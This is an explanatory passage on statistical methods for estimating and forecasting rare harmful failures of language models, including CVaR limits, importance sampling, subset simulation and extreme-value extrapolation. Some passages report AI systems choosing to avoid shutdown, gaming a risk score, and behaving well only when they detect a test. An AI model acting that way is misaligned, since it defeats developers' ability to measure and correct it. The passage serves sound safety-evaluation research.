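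The candidates can also be prompts. In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo and colleagues use limits of this kind to choose the instructions that a deployer gives a language model. A deployer could write ten versions of a chatbot's instructions, score each version's answers to the same calibration questions, discard every version whose limit on CVaR is too high, and choose the most helpful of the rest. If none passes, the deployer can't offer any of them with that guarantee, possibly because it has too few calibration questions.

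### Caution against usefulness

A limit can be valid but so cautious that it makes a system nearly useless. For example, a program that marks every pixel of a scan as tumour never misses a tumour. In *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) find that the earlier method is often too cautious, and they propose one that gives tighter limits.

The method sorts n calibration losses, which divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 bins. If old and new cases come from the same source and no two losses are equal, a batch of m new losses is equally likely to produce any possible set of bin counts. With two old losses and two new ones, for instance, there are six possible sets, each with a probability of one in six. The method draws many random sets of counts, raises every new loss to the top of its bin, and calculates the CVaR each time. The 95% confidence limit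 is the value that 95% of these results do not exceed.

The experiments covered finding polyps in images of the gut, naming objects in photographs, and identifying emotions in Reddit comments. The loss was the share of correct answers that the model missed, such as an emotion that it failed to list. Each of the 1,000 runs used 200 cases to set a threshold and 500 others to measure the tail. On the Reddit comments, the version of Quantile Risk Control designed for CVaR kept the measured CVaR within the limit in every run, but it attached an average of 11.1 of the 28 possible emotions to each comment. The new method attached an average of 5.4 and kept within the limit in 92.5% of runs. On the photographs, Quantile Risk Control listed an average of 6.8 objects, while the new method listed 3.3 and kept within the limit in 95.9% of runs.

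The comparison also included conformal tail risk control, which Catherine Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025 for harmful outputs from language models. As Shi and colleagues describe it, the method estimates the tail measure from the sorted calibration losses and adds a correction for sampling error. The correction relies on an approximation that becomes exact only as the calibration set grows toward infinity. With 200 cases, the method kept within the limit in about 84% of runs on all three tasks, short of the target. The shortfall is unsurprising, since the 95% CVaR of 200 cases depends on only ten losses. None of the tasks involved a language model writing free text, so the result is better evidence about small calibration sets than about how the method would handle a chatbot's toxic answers. A deployer with a few hundred graded cases would still do better with a method whose guarantee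 holds at that size.

Even a good calibration set will usually not include a case as bad as the worst one that comes later. If no two losses are equal, the chance that none of m new losses exceeds the largest of n old ones is n/(n + m). With 200 old cases and 500 new ones, that chance is 29%, which leaves a 71% chance that at least one new case is worse than anything in the calibration set. A limit on CVaR accounts for such cases in the average over the tail, but does not limit any single loss.

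### Data unlike the calibration set

These guarantees all assume that future cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. The proofs use this assumption to treat a new loss as equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of old ones. When new cases are harder, their losses rank near the top more often, and the guarantee no longer applies to the calculated limit.

In System B, if requests that cause a loss of 100 grow from 1% of traffic to 3%, the 95% CVaR rises from 20 to 60, even though the model and its threshold have not changed. A deployer that had promised to keep the CVaR below 30 would have broken that promise. People who deliberately look for bad outputs cause a more extreme shift, because they concentrate on the requests that the system handles worst.

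The confidence level does not account for differences between the calibration data and production traffic. At 95% confidence, about one calibration set in 20 will make an unsafe setting look acceptable by chance, and that 5% covers only random sampling error. A deployer can reduce the risk by calibrating on recent production traffic and recalibrating when the traffic changes, but someone has to grade the new cases, and the old guarantee does not hold until recalibration is finished.

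### Starting from a prior

The 95% in the rule of three is how often the tests would reveal at least one failure in a system whose failure rate equals the rule's upper limit. It is not the probability that this particular system is safe. To get that probability, an analyst must use Bayes' theorem to combine the test results with a prior, which is a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed before the test.

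With a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 3,000 clean tests give a 95% probability that the rate is below about one in 1,000, almost the same answer as before. A prior makes a practical difference when it is based on real information. Suppose the previous version of a model passed 10,000 tests without a failure. If the developer counts those tests in full, the 95% limit on the new version's failure rate after its own 3,000 clean tests falls to about one in 4,300. If each old test counts as a tenth of a new one, the limit is about one in 1,300. The developer can't determine the right weight from the test results, because it depends on how much the new version resembles the old.

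*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to language models. It defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failure, and weights each kind of task by how often users ask for it. A model that fails on 0.1% of coding tasks and 1% of legal ones has an overall failure rate of 0.19% if nine in ten tasks are coding, but 0.55% if half are. Good results in Python also raise the reliability estimate for C++, because the tasks are related, but coding results don't change the estimate for legal tasks. The method applies only when every task starts in a fresh session, which excludes agents and long conversations where one mistake can lead to another.

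Any single prior is open to dispute, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use a set of priors and report the range of conclusions. For rare failures, that range can be very wide. Suppose two analysts estimate the probability that a model with 3,000 clean tests will handle its next million requests without a failure. The first uses the uniform prior and gets 0.3%. The second starts with an even chance that the model never fails in this way, otherwise uses the uniform prior, and gets 99.97%. Both have applied Bayes' theorem correctly to the same results. After a further million clean requests, the first analyst's probability of no failures in the next million would rise to only 50%.

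## How can very rare failures be measured with few samples?

Importance sampling estimates how often a rare failure occurs by sampling from a source in which the failure is common, then correcting for the difference between that source and the original. With a language model, the source is often an altered copy of the model that gives the bad output much more frequently. A tester can also keep the original model and choose inputs on which it tends to fail.

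The correction is a weight. If the original model gives an output x with probability p(x) and the substitute gives it with probability q(x), each bad output counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. With n samples from the substitute,

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the bad outputs.

Suppose a model gives a bad output once in 10,000 answers, and a substitute model gives one half the time. In the ideal case, the substitute makes every version of the bad output 5,000 times more likely, so the tester counts each one as 1/5,000, or 0.0002, of a bad output. About 250 of 500 samples from the substitute will be bad, which gives an estimate of about 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, the true rate. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is about 0.0000045, or 4.5% of the rate. The tester would expect only 0.05 bad outputs in 500 samples from the original model, and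 would need 5 million samples from it to get the same precision.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true rate. The substitute produces each bad output x with probability q(x), and x is weighted by p(x)/q(x), so it contributes q(x) × p(x)/q(x) = p(x) on average. Adding up p(x) over all bad outputs gives the original model's failure rate. This works for any substitute that can produce every bad output the original can.

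These methods are much older than language models. Engineers use them to estimate the chance that a structure will fail. Researchers who test driverless cars in simulation make dangerous moves by other drivers more common, then reweight the crashes to correct for this.

### What a substitute can miss

The average estimate over many runs is correct, but a tester usually has only one run, and the estimate from that run can be badly wrong. Suppose the bad outputs are dangerous medical answers. Half name the wrong drug and half give the wrong dose, so each kind of mistake has a probability of 0.00005. The substitute names the wrong drug in half its answers but gives a wrong dose only once in a million. Each wrong-drug answer then has a weight of 0.0001, and each wrong-dose answer has a weight of 50.

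In about 1,999 of every 2,000 runs, the 500 samples contain no wrong doses, and the estimate is about 0.00005, half the true rate. In the remaining run, a single wrong dose raises the estimate to about 0.1, a thousand times too high. Averaging over many runs would cancel these errors, but someone with only one run can't do that.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They split the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) into two parts:

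variance = (p²/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here p is the true failure rate and r is the share of the substitute's outputs that are failures. D measures how unevenly the substitute raises the probabilities of different failures, and is zero if the substitute raises them all by the same factor. In the ideal case, r is 0.5 and D is 0. In the medical example, r is still 0.5, but D is about 125,000, and the standard error with 500 samples is about 0.0022. That is five times the standard error from taking 500 samples from the original model.

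The tester would probably not notice. A common check, the effective sample size, depends on how much the weights in a sample differ. In the typical run, every failure is a wrong-drug error with the same weight, so the check gives a perfect score. Yang and colleagues warn that such checks cannot reveal failures that never appear in the sample.

Defensive sampling partly fixes this by drawing some samples from the original model. If a tenth come from the original, no weight can exceed 10, so a stray wrong dose distorts the estimate less. But wrong doses don't become much easier to find, and 500 samples would still contain none 99.7% of the time.

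Searches over inputs can fail in the same way. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers events with probabilities from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion. It reports that for the rarest of these, importance sampling over inputs often finds no input that triggers the event, so the estimate is zero.

### Harmful answers to a fixed request

Angell and colleagues first drew 10,000 answers to each of their 313 harmful requests for all five models. They then used importance sampling to avoid drawing so many.

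| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 look almost equally safe on one try, but with repeated sampling Llama gives harmful help on nearly three times as many requests.

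The researchers used a steered copy of each model as the substitute, shifting its internal activity while it wrote. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but it also moves the copy further from the original and makes the weights more uneven. To limit the mismatch, the researchers could blend in the original model's word probabilities or let the original finish the answer. They compared settings on a tenth of the requests, chose the combination that seemed likely to give the steadiest estimates, and used it for all the requests.

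With 500 to 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples, a 10- to 20-fold reduction. The reduction would be 10,000-fold in the ideal case, but harmful answers take many forms, and steering cannot make them all more likely by the same factor. The ordinary estimates are also too noisy to reveal a much larger reduction. For example, if 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

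The comparison also left out every request that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 tries, which was 26% of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. The agreement is therefore good evidence for rates around one in 1,000, but weaker evidence for a rate of one in 10,000, at which 37% of requests would be left out by chance.

Estimates that need fewer samples let the researchers test how much wording matters. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate of harmful answers was about one in 8 million in the original wording and 28% in the worst paraphrase. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates quickly produced harmful answers. A query-level risk therefore describes one wording of a request, so a tester who wants to know about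 users' requests in general has to extrapolate from many queries.

The very low estimates are harder to trust. For one request, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers was five in a trillion. Nobody can check this directly, because a tester would need to sample about 200 billion answers in the ordinary way to expect a single harmful one. A substitute that missed the most likely kind of harmful answer could produce a similarly low estimate.

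The method also worked on harmless questions. Angell and colleagues measured how often two models flattered users by agreeing too readily and how often they invented facts, for example about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist. On 20 leading questions for each behaviour, importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

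Importance sampling does not correct the grader's mistakes, but it can make them easier to spot. In the ideal case above, half of the substitute's 500 outputs are normal, and each has a weight of about 2. Wrongly flagging one of them adds 2/500, or 0.004, to the estimate, which is 40 times the true failure rate. A tester should therefore read the flagged outputs with the largest weights first.

Computing the importance weights requires the probability of each output under both models, and steering requires access to the model's internals. Developers can do both with their own systems, but outsiders can use this method only on models whose parameters are public.

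### Rare events across a whole output

The weights vary more as outputs get longer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the weight of a whole output is the product of one ratio for each token. After 50 tokens, the weight is about 117 if every ratio is 1.1, but about 0.005 if every ratio is 0.9. Small mismatches at each step can therefore let a few outputs dominate the estimate. The problem is worse for agents that take hundreds of steps.

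Steering also needs examples of the behaviour, both to create the substitute and to tune it. For a failure that nobody has yet seen, getting those examples is itself a rare-event problem. Yang and colleagues propose a method that does not need them, called iterative unalignment. It trains a copy of the model to increase

search signal − λ × distance from the original model.

The search signal is a number that rises as the event becomes more likely, even in outputs where the event does not happen. If the event is that a certain word appears, the signal can be the average log-probability of that word at each step. The distance term compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, and λ sets how much that distance matters. If λ is too low, the copy produces the event in only a few easy ways and the estimate comes out too low, so the method raises λ when the observed weights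 become too uneven. It lowers λ when the weights are steady, because the event stays too rare if λ is too high. After training, the tester draws fresh samples from the copy and reweights them.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 319 harmless or mildly offensive events, such as whether a particular word appears in a continuation of "Once upon a time". They chose word events because they could calculate the true probabilities precisely. In each ordinary run of the model, they added up the probability of the target word at every step until it appeared. The average of these sums is the probability that the word appears at all, and every run contributes to it, even if the word never appears. This gave reliable reference values down to about one in a billion, but the same calculation isn't possible for most real failures.

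For ten word events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 outputs of 50 tokens to estimate the true probability within a factor of ten 95% of the time. Ordinary sampling needed about 92 million outputs. Training the copy took another 38,400 outputs, but the method still used about 950 times less compute in total than ordinary sampling.

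The method was a poor choice for more common events because training the copy took more compute than it saved. One such event was three words appearing in a set order, which happened about once in 10,000 outputs. The trained copy needed 256 samples where ordinary sampling needed 29,000, but with training included, the method used more than twice as much compute.

The savings also shrank when an event could happen in more ways. For events that required three words in a set order, the largest reduction in samples was 2,090-fold. When the same words could appear in any order, it was 196-fold, or about 11-fold after counting training. This matters for safety because a model can give dangerous advice in far more ways than it can use three words.

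*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts methods from statistical physics and chemistry. Its sampler makes repeated local changes to an output and favours changes that raise a score. Yang and colleagues compared this sampler with their own method. The sampler had 38% more computing time but found no events rarer than about one in 100,000. Although Yang and colleagues developed the competing method, the result is consistent with the general difficulty of reaching an isolated failure by small steps.

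All these results come from GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion), writing at most 50 tokens. The gains were generally smaller on Gemma-2. The search signals were also unusually good, because the probability of a word is a direct guide to whether it will appear. A developer worried about an agent deleting a database could use the probability of a delete command as the signal, but this would miss deletions that happen some other way, and the penalty on distance cannot recover them.

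### Finding the inputs that fail

Some failures depend more on the input than on chance. For these, the tester can leave the model unchanged, draw inputs from a new distribution, and weight each result by the input's probability in the original test distribution divided by its probability in the new one. The tester chose both distributions and knows these probabilities exactly, so the method works on models available only through a company's servers.

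*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* does this for its maths templates, each with about 100,000 possible ways to fill the blanks. A failure is a wrong majority vote among several answers to the same problem. To find a better distribution of inputs, the researchers use the cross-entropy method:

1. Give every value of every blank an equal chance.
2. Fill in a batch of problems, run the model and keep the ones it fails.
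3. Weight each failure to correct for the current sampling probabilities, and calculate how often each value appears among the weighted failures.
4. Move each value's probability a tenth of the way towards that share. If the batch contains no failures, leave the probabilities alone.
5. Repeat for ten rounds.
6. Mix in some of the original distribution as a precaution, then estimate the failure rate by importance sampling.

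Suppose a blank has ten possible values, and one of them appears in 82% of failures. The chance of sampling that value starts at 10%, rises to about 17% after one round and reaches about 57% after ten. Failures are then nearly five times as common in the sample as they were at the start, so each failure with that value is given a weight of about 0.18 (10% divided by 57%) when estimating the failure rate.

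The method works because failures were highly concentrated on problems with particular numbers. As noted above, 82% of gpt-oss-20b-low's failures involved the fraction 2/7. On another template, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's failures occurred when the ratio of sugar to water contained the number 1, which the model read as one cup and unnecessarily converted to teaspoons. On a third template, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures involved the number 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. Developers can also use these patterns to see what to fix.

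The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on the template with the number 35. The median saving across 17 combinations of model and template was much smaller, about 4.6-fold, with the largest number of votes and a tenth of the original distribution mixed in. On one template, where Gemini failed 2.6% of the time and its errors were more spread out, the method saved nothing.

Majority voting increases the savings because it removes random errors and leaves the consistent ones. On one template, the saving for Qwen rose from 3.7-fold with four votes to 16.4-fold with 16. On the template that produced the 156-fold result, the saving was only 1.1-fold with four votes. A chatbot normally gives each user one answer, so the smaller figures may be closer to what a developer would see in ordinary use.

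The measurements were precise enough to separate models that all score above 99.9%. On the template where Qwen failed 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b-low, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failure rate fell between theirs, at 0.033%. These rates assume that every version of the problem is equally likely, which would not be true of problems from real users.

The method also has to find its first failures by ordinary sampling. If a model fails once in a million problems, a first batch of 100,000 has a 90% chance of containing no failures, in which case the probabilities don't change. The researchers left out combinations with too few failures to measure. The paper's evidence is strongest for failure rates of roughly one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, which are higher than the one in 100,000 meant by "five nines" in its title.

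### Reaching a severe failure in stages

Subset simulation can start without any examples of the target failure, as long as the tester can measure how close an output comes to it. It writes a small probability as a product of larger ones:

P(severe) = P(mild) × P(moderate, given mild) × P(severe, given moderate)

If three factors are each about one in ten, the tester can estimate each with a modest sample, even though their product is about one in 1,000. *SCARCE* (2026) adapts this method to language models and describes it as long established in structural engineering.

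*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses subset simulation in a framework called RareTrap. It measures behaviours such as over-generation, where a model produces an extremely long response and raises computing costs. The paper estimates the chance that a response from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort would reach 20,000 tokens.

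They started with 1,000 artificial prompts and kept the 100 that produced the longest responses, all at least 878 tokens long. From each of these they created nine more prompts through a series of small random changes, rejecting any change that brought the response below 878 tokens. This gave 1,000 prompts that met the first cut-off, and they again kept the 100 with the longest responses.

| Stage | New prompts tested | Tokens needed to pass | Share that passed |
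| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 878 | 10% |
| 2 | 900 | 1,719 | 10% |
| 3 | 900 | 8,118 | 10% |
| 4 | 900 | 20,000 | 33.5% |

The estimate from 3,700 tests is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335, or about one in 3,000. Ordinary sampling with 3,700 prompts would produce about one such response on average. If all the samples within each stage were independent, the standard error would be about 17% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need roughly 100,000 prompts to be that precise. The real error is probably larger, because prompts made by small changes to the same starting prompt tend to produce similar responses.

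RareTrap makes its prompts by drawing random numbers and converting them into strings of 40 tokens from a small language model's vocabulary, not by collecting questions people have asked. The figure of one in 3,000 therefore doesn't estimate how often Claude's users get such responses. On these prompts, the open model Phi-4-reasoning reached 20,000 tokens all 200 times. It would be unusable if ordinary requests had the same effect. Eshra and colleagues describe their figures as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

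The choice of prompt generator can greatly change the result. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2's over-generation rate was 54.5% with prompts based on its own vocabulary and 0.93% with prompts based on Qwen3-0.6B's. Using the same generator for every model makes a comparison fairer, but only for that artificial set of prompts.

Even then, other parts of a system can affect the comparison. With the same generator, GPT-5.4 at its highest effort reached 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of prompts, about 39 times Claude's rate. But the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude, which probably kept many responses short. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest responses, hidden reasoning used the whole token allowance, so the user would have received no text.

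Eshra and colleagues checked their method against ordinary sampling in four cases, with five runs each, and the average estimate fell within the 95% confidence interval in all four. They do not claim the same accuracy for much rarer events. Ties can also bias the estimates, because many prompts may produce responses of the same length, which leaves the top tenth poorly defined.

A larger obstacle is that for many failures, there is no obvious way to measure how close a sample came. If the failure is a 20,000-token response, an 8,000-token response is closer to it than an 800-token one. It is much harder to judge which of two harmless actions brings an agent closer to deleting a database. If the score only records whether the deletion happened, every early sample gets a zero, and the method has no basis for selecting the ones closer to failure.

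### Sampling from the original model alone

Weighted ensemble sampling also works in stages, but it follows answers to a single prompt as the model generates them. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method from physical simulations. The original model generates every token, so the tester doesn't need a substitute model.

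Suppose the model starts 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few words, the tester sorts the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in the failure. If 98 look harmless and two look risky, the groups have total weights of 0.98 and 0.02. The tester then drops some harmless answers and copies the risky ones until each group has 50. Each group keeps its total weight, so each harmless answer now has a weight of 0.0196 and each risky one 0.0004. The model then continues all 100 answers. If five of the risky answers and none of the others end in failure, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. The tester can also repeat the sorting at later points, updating the weights each time.

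The estimate is unbiased even if the tester sorts the answers badly. Poor sorting wastes samples and makes the estimate noisier, but the weights cannot become extremely large, as they can with a bad substitute. With two equally sized groups, a failure that starts out looking harmless counts at most twice as much as it would in ordinary sampling. The tester could still miss it, because harmless-looking answers make up only half the sample.

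Liu and colleagues sort the answers using the model's internal signals, so the tester again needs access to them. They report better efficiency than ordinary sampling on several safety tasks, with both small and large models. The method also works well when the definition of failure changes. If the developer decides that the grader's cut-off was too lenient, the tester can rescore the finished answers, keep their weights and get an unbiased estimate under the new definition. A substitute built for the old definition might almost never produce the answers that count as failures only under the new one.

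## Can a failure be forecast before anyone has seen it?

Most of the methods described so far measure a failure by producing it, even if only in an altered model or on artificial prompts. A developer whose tests produce no failures has nothing to measure this way. Two lines of research try to estimate the risk in that case. One extrapolates from near misses, which are queries that got a good answer but had a measurable chance of a bad one. The other tries to calculate the risk from a model's internal workings, without finding any input that causes the failure.

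### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe a forecasting method from Anthropic that relies on query-level risk. Suppose 1,000 test queries all get safe answers. They look identical on a list of passes and failures, but one may have a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer and another a one-in-a-thousand chance. The method uses the riskiest few to predict how risky the worst query will be among a much larger number:

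1. Measure the query-level risk p of every test query.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of the test queries score at least as high as each. With 1,000 queries, the share is about 1/1,000 for the top score and 2/1,000 for the next.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share against the score.
5. If the deployed model will receive n queries, extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

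If the riskiest query in 100 has p = 0.0001 and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 0.001, then −ln p shrinks from 9.21 to 6.91, or by a quarter. On a straight line, −ln p shrinks by another quarter every time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Queries | −ln p | Score | Highest p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | −1.65 | 0.006 |
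| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | −1.36 | 0.02 |

The double logarithm keeps the forecast between 0 and 1. The highest p rises tenfold between the first two rows, and repeating that rise would give 0.1 at 100,000 queries and an impossible 10 at ten million.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes how the largest values in a sample grow with its size, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Its central theorem is that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution, depending on whether the tail falls off roughly exponentially, more slowly, or stops at an upper limit. Jones and colleagues assume the exponential type, known as the Gumbel distribution. Far enough out in such a tail, each one-unit increase in score divides the share of queries that score higher by the same factor, so the logarithm of that share falls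 in a straight line.

Jones and colleagues justify choosing the Gumbel only by analogy. When developers train a language model with more computing power, the logarithm of its loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power. They suggest that trying more queries resembles training for longer, since both search for a higher probability. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but tests are needed to show that it is reliable.

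### Three forecasts and their errors

The same line gives three kinds of forecast. The worst-query risk is the highest p among all the queries, which is 0.02 at 100,000 queries in the example. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose p exceeds some threshold. In the example, about one query in 6.6 million would have at least a 10% chance of a bad answer. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer if the model answers each query once. If the line in the example described all 100,000 queries, this chance would be about 54% because many small risks add up, even though no single query would be expected to have a risk much above 2%. Jones and colleagues saw the same pattern in their data.

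The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries about each. To save computation, they defined p in most tests as the probability of one fixed sentence that reveals a key fact, or of the key word in that sentence. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the true values in much larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their baseline, the log-normal method, fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

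The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through top ten | Log-normal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Although the average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The average is high mostly because of the other 28%, which must have been off by a typical factor of more than 1,000. A developer can't tell which group a single forecast belongs to, and the method doesn't give a margin of error.

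The line was too low in 34% of the worst-query forecasts, and the log-normal method was too low in 72%. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The line's average error fell from 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the log-normal method barely improved.

A model can reveal the same fact in many different words, so a fixed sentence is a poor proxy for harm. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 answers per query and counting those that contained the key word. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. The 0.17 is much smaller than the earlier 1.7, but the risks were also much higher here, which left less room for an error of many powers of ten. In absolute terms, the forecasts were off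 by 17 percentage points on average. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would have more than a 50% chance of success.

Another experiment involved no attackers. The researchers wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, for jobs in fields such as sales and medicine. They then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as avoiding a shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. The advantage was smaller when no system prompt in the test had raised the probability above 50%, which is when a forecast is most needed. In those cases, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, respectively.

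### How far the line can reach

The simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times as large as the tests. Extrapolating from 1,000 test queries to the 2.5 billion messages that ChatGPT was receiving daily in 2025 would require a factor of 2.5 million. Jones and colleagues argue that this takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. In their tests of worst-query risk, the error did not grow much between 10,000 and 90,000 queries, which is mildly encouraging. But that range covers only a factor of nine, and a linear fit that holds over three powers of ten can fail over the next three.

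Like the limits on CVaR, the forecasts assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't. A test of 100 queries also contains little of the tail, because its ten highest scores span the entire top tenth. A different sample of 100 could give a noticeably different line.

Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with their importance-sampling estimates of real harmful answers. They used the estimates for 30% of 7,725 paraphrased requests to predict how likely the worst risk among the other 70% was to exceed various thresholds. The test was easy because the second set was only about twice as large and a random split puts paraphrases of the same request in both sets.

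### Where the forecasts go wrong

The most serious challenge to the method comes from *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), which tested it on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of prompts that people had sent to chatbots. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all 11 models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

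One example used 250 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 2,050 others, and the forecast was about 60 times too low. The example was chosen to illustrate a large error, so it isn't typical. The error is still sobering because the second set was only about eight times as large as the first. A model wrote all the queries in the Anthropic tests from similar instructions, so they were less varied than real prompts and may have been easier to forecast.

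Schwarzer and Niekum trace the error to three sources. One is chance, since another sample of test queries would have different top scores. Chance also tends to make forecasts too high, because the usual procedure treats the top score among 1,000 queries as a one-in-1,001 event, while on a logarithmic scale such a score is rarer than that on average. The fitted line is therefore too steep and predicts too much risk. This may help explain why the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were more often too high than too low.

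Curvature is another source of error. The forecast is too low if the tail is heavier than exponential, because scores then climb faster than the line, and too high if the tail is lighter.

The worst errors come from kinds of input that the test doesn't contain. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a style of jailbreak that the model handles very badly. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including none, whereas 100,000 real queries would include about ten. If the test includes none, its top scores come only from ordinary queries, and the line can be perfectly straight without giving any information about the jailbreak. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that when scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only the common inputs can succeed.

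### Training a model to be predictable

They respond by changing the model instead of the forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, use the small set to forecast the highest risks in the large one, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error.

A model can become more predictable by behaving badly more consistently. In a version without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks the part of each adjustment that would raise a risk score.

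One test of this method used a game in which a small language model must keep a password secret. About one prompt in 300 was an attack optimised against the model, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained no such attack. Training with this method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Ordinary safety training, which only reduces the risk scores, cut it by a factor of less than 6, although it lowered the highest risk about as much. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a version of the method designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and the forecast improved on 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

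A model could also lower its score without becoming safer. The score covered only the first token of the reply, so the model might have learned to reveal the password later. The researchers checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger, 4-billion-parameter model. The original version leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained version in none.

The results are good evidence that training can straighten a tail whose rare inputs are already in the training data. They don't show that it helps with a kind of attack nobody has thought of, because the new sets contained only kinds of input that had appeared in training. The method also requires risk scores for a deployment-sized set of inputs during training, so it makes most sense for a developer who will need many forecasts later. The largest model the researchers trained had 8 billion parameters.

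### Estimating risk without a failing input

Extrapolation works only if the tests contain near misses. The Alignment Research Center is concerned with failures that may produce no near misses. For example, a model might behave well whenever an input looks like a test and do harm only when it has a real opportunity. Testers can search for inputs that make such a model misbehave, but the model may detect that almost all of them are tests. The Center therefore wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding an input that causes one.

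It gives a simple example of how this could work. Suppose an action counts as catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 specific ways at once. If researchers could find the internal feature behind each one, and each feature were active on one input in 100, they could multiply the probabilities to get (1/100)^20, or 10^−40. No amount of sampling could measure a probability that small. The multiplication assumes that the features are independent, and much of the difficulty is knowing when they are.

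A more general approach is to pass a whole distribution of inputs through the network instead of one input at a time. A neural network is a series of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives, called activations. For example, a one-layer network might double its input and add 1, with any output above 9 counting as a failure. If the input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the output follows a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. An output of 9 is four standard deviations above the mean, so we can calculate that the probability of failure is about one in 32,000 without running the network on any input.

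Real layers also apply nonlinear functions to their inputs, so a distribution that starts as a bell curve doesn't stay a bell curve. The simplest version of the method replaces the true distribution after each layer with the bell curve that has the same means, variances and correlations, then uses that as the input to the next layer.

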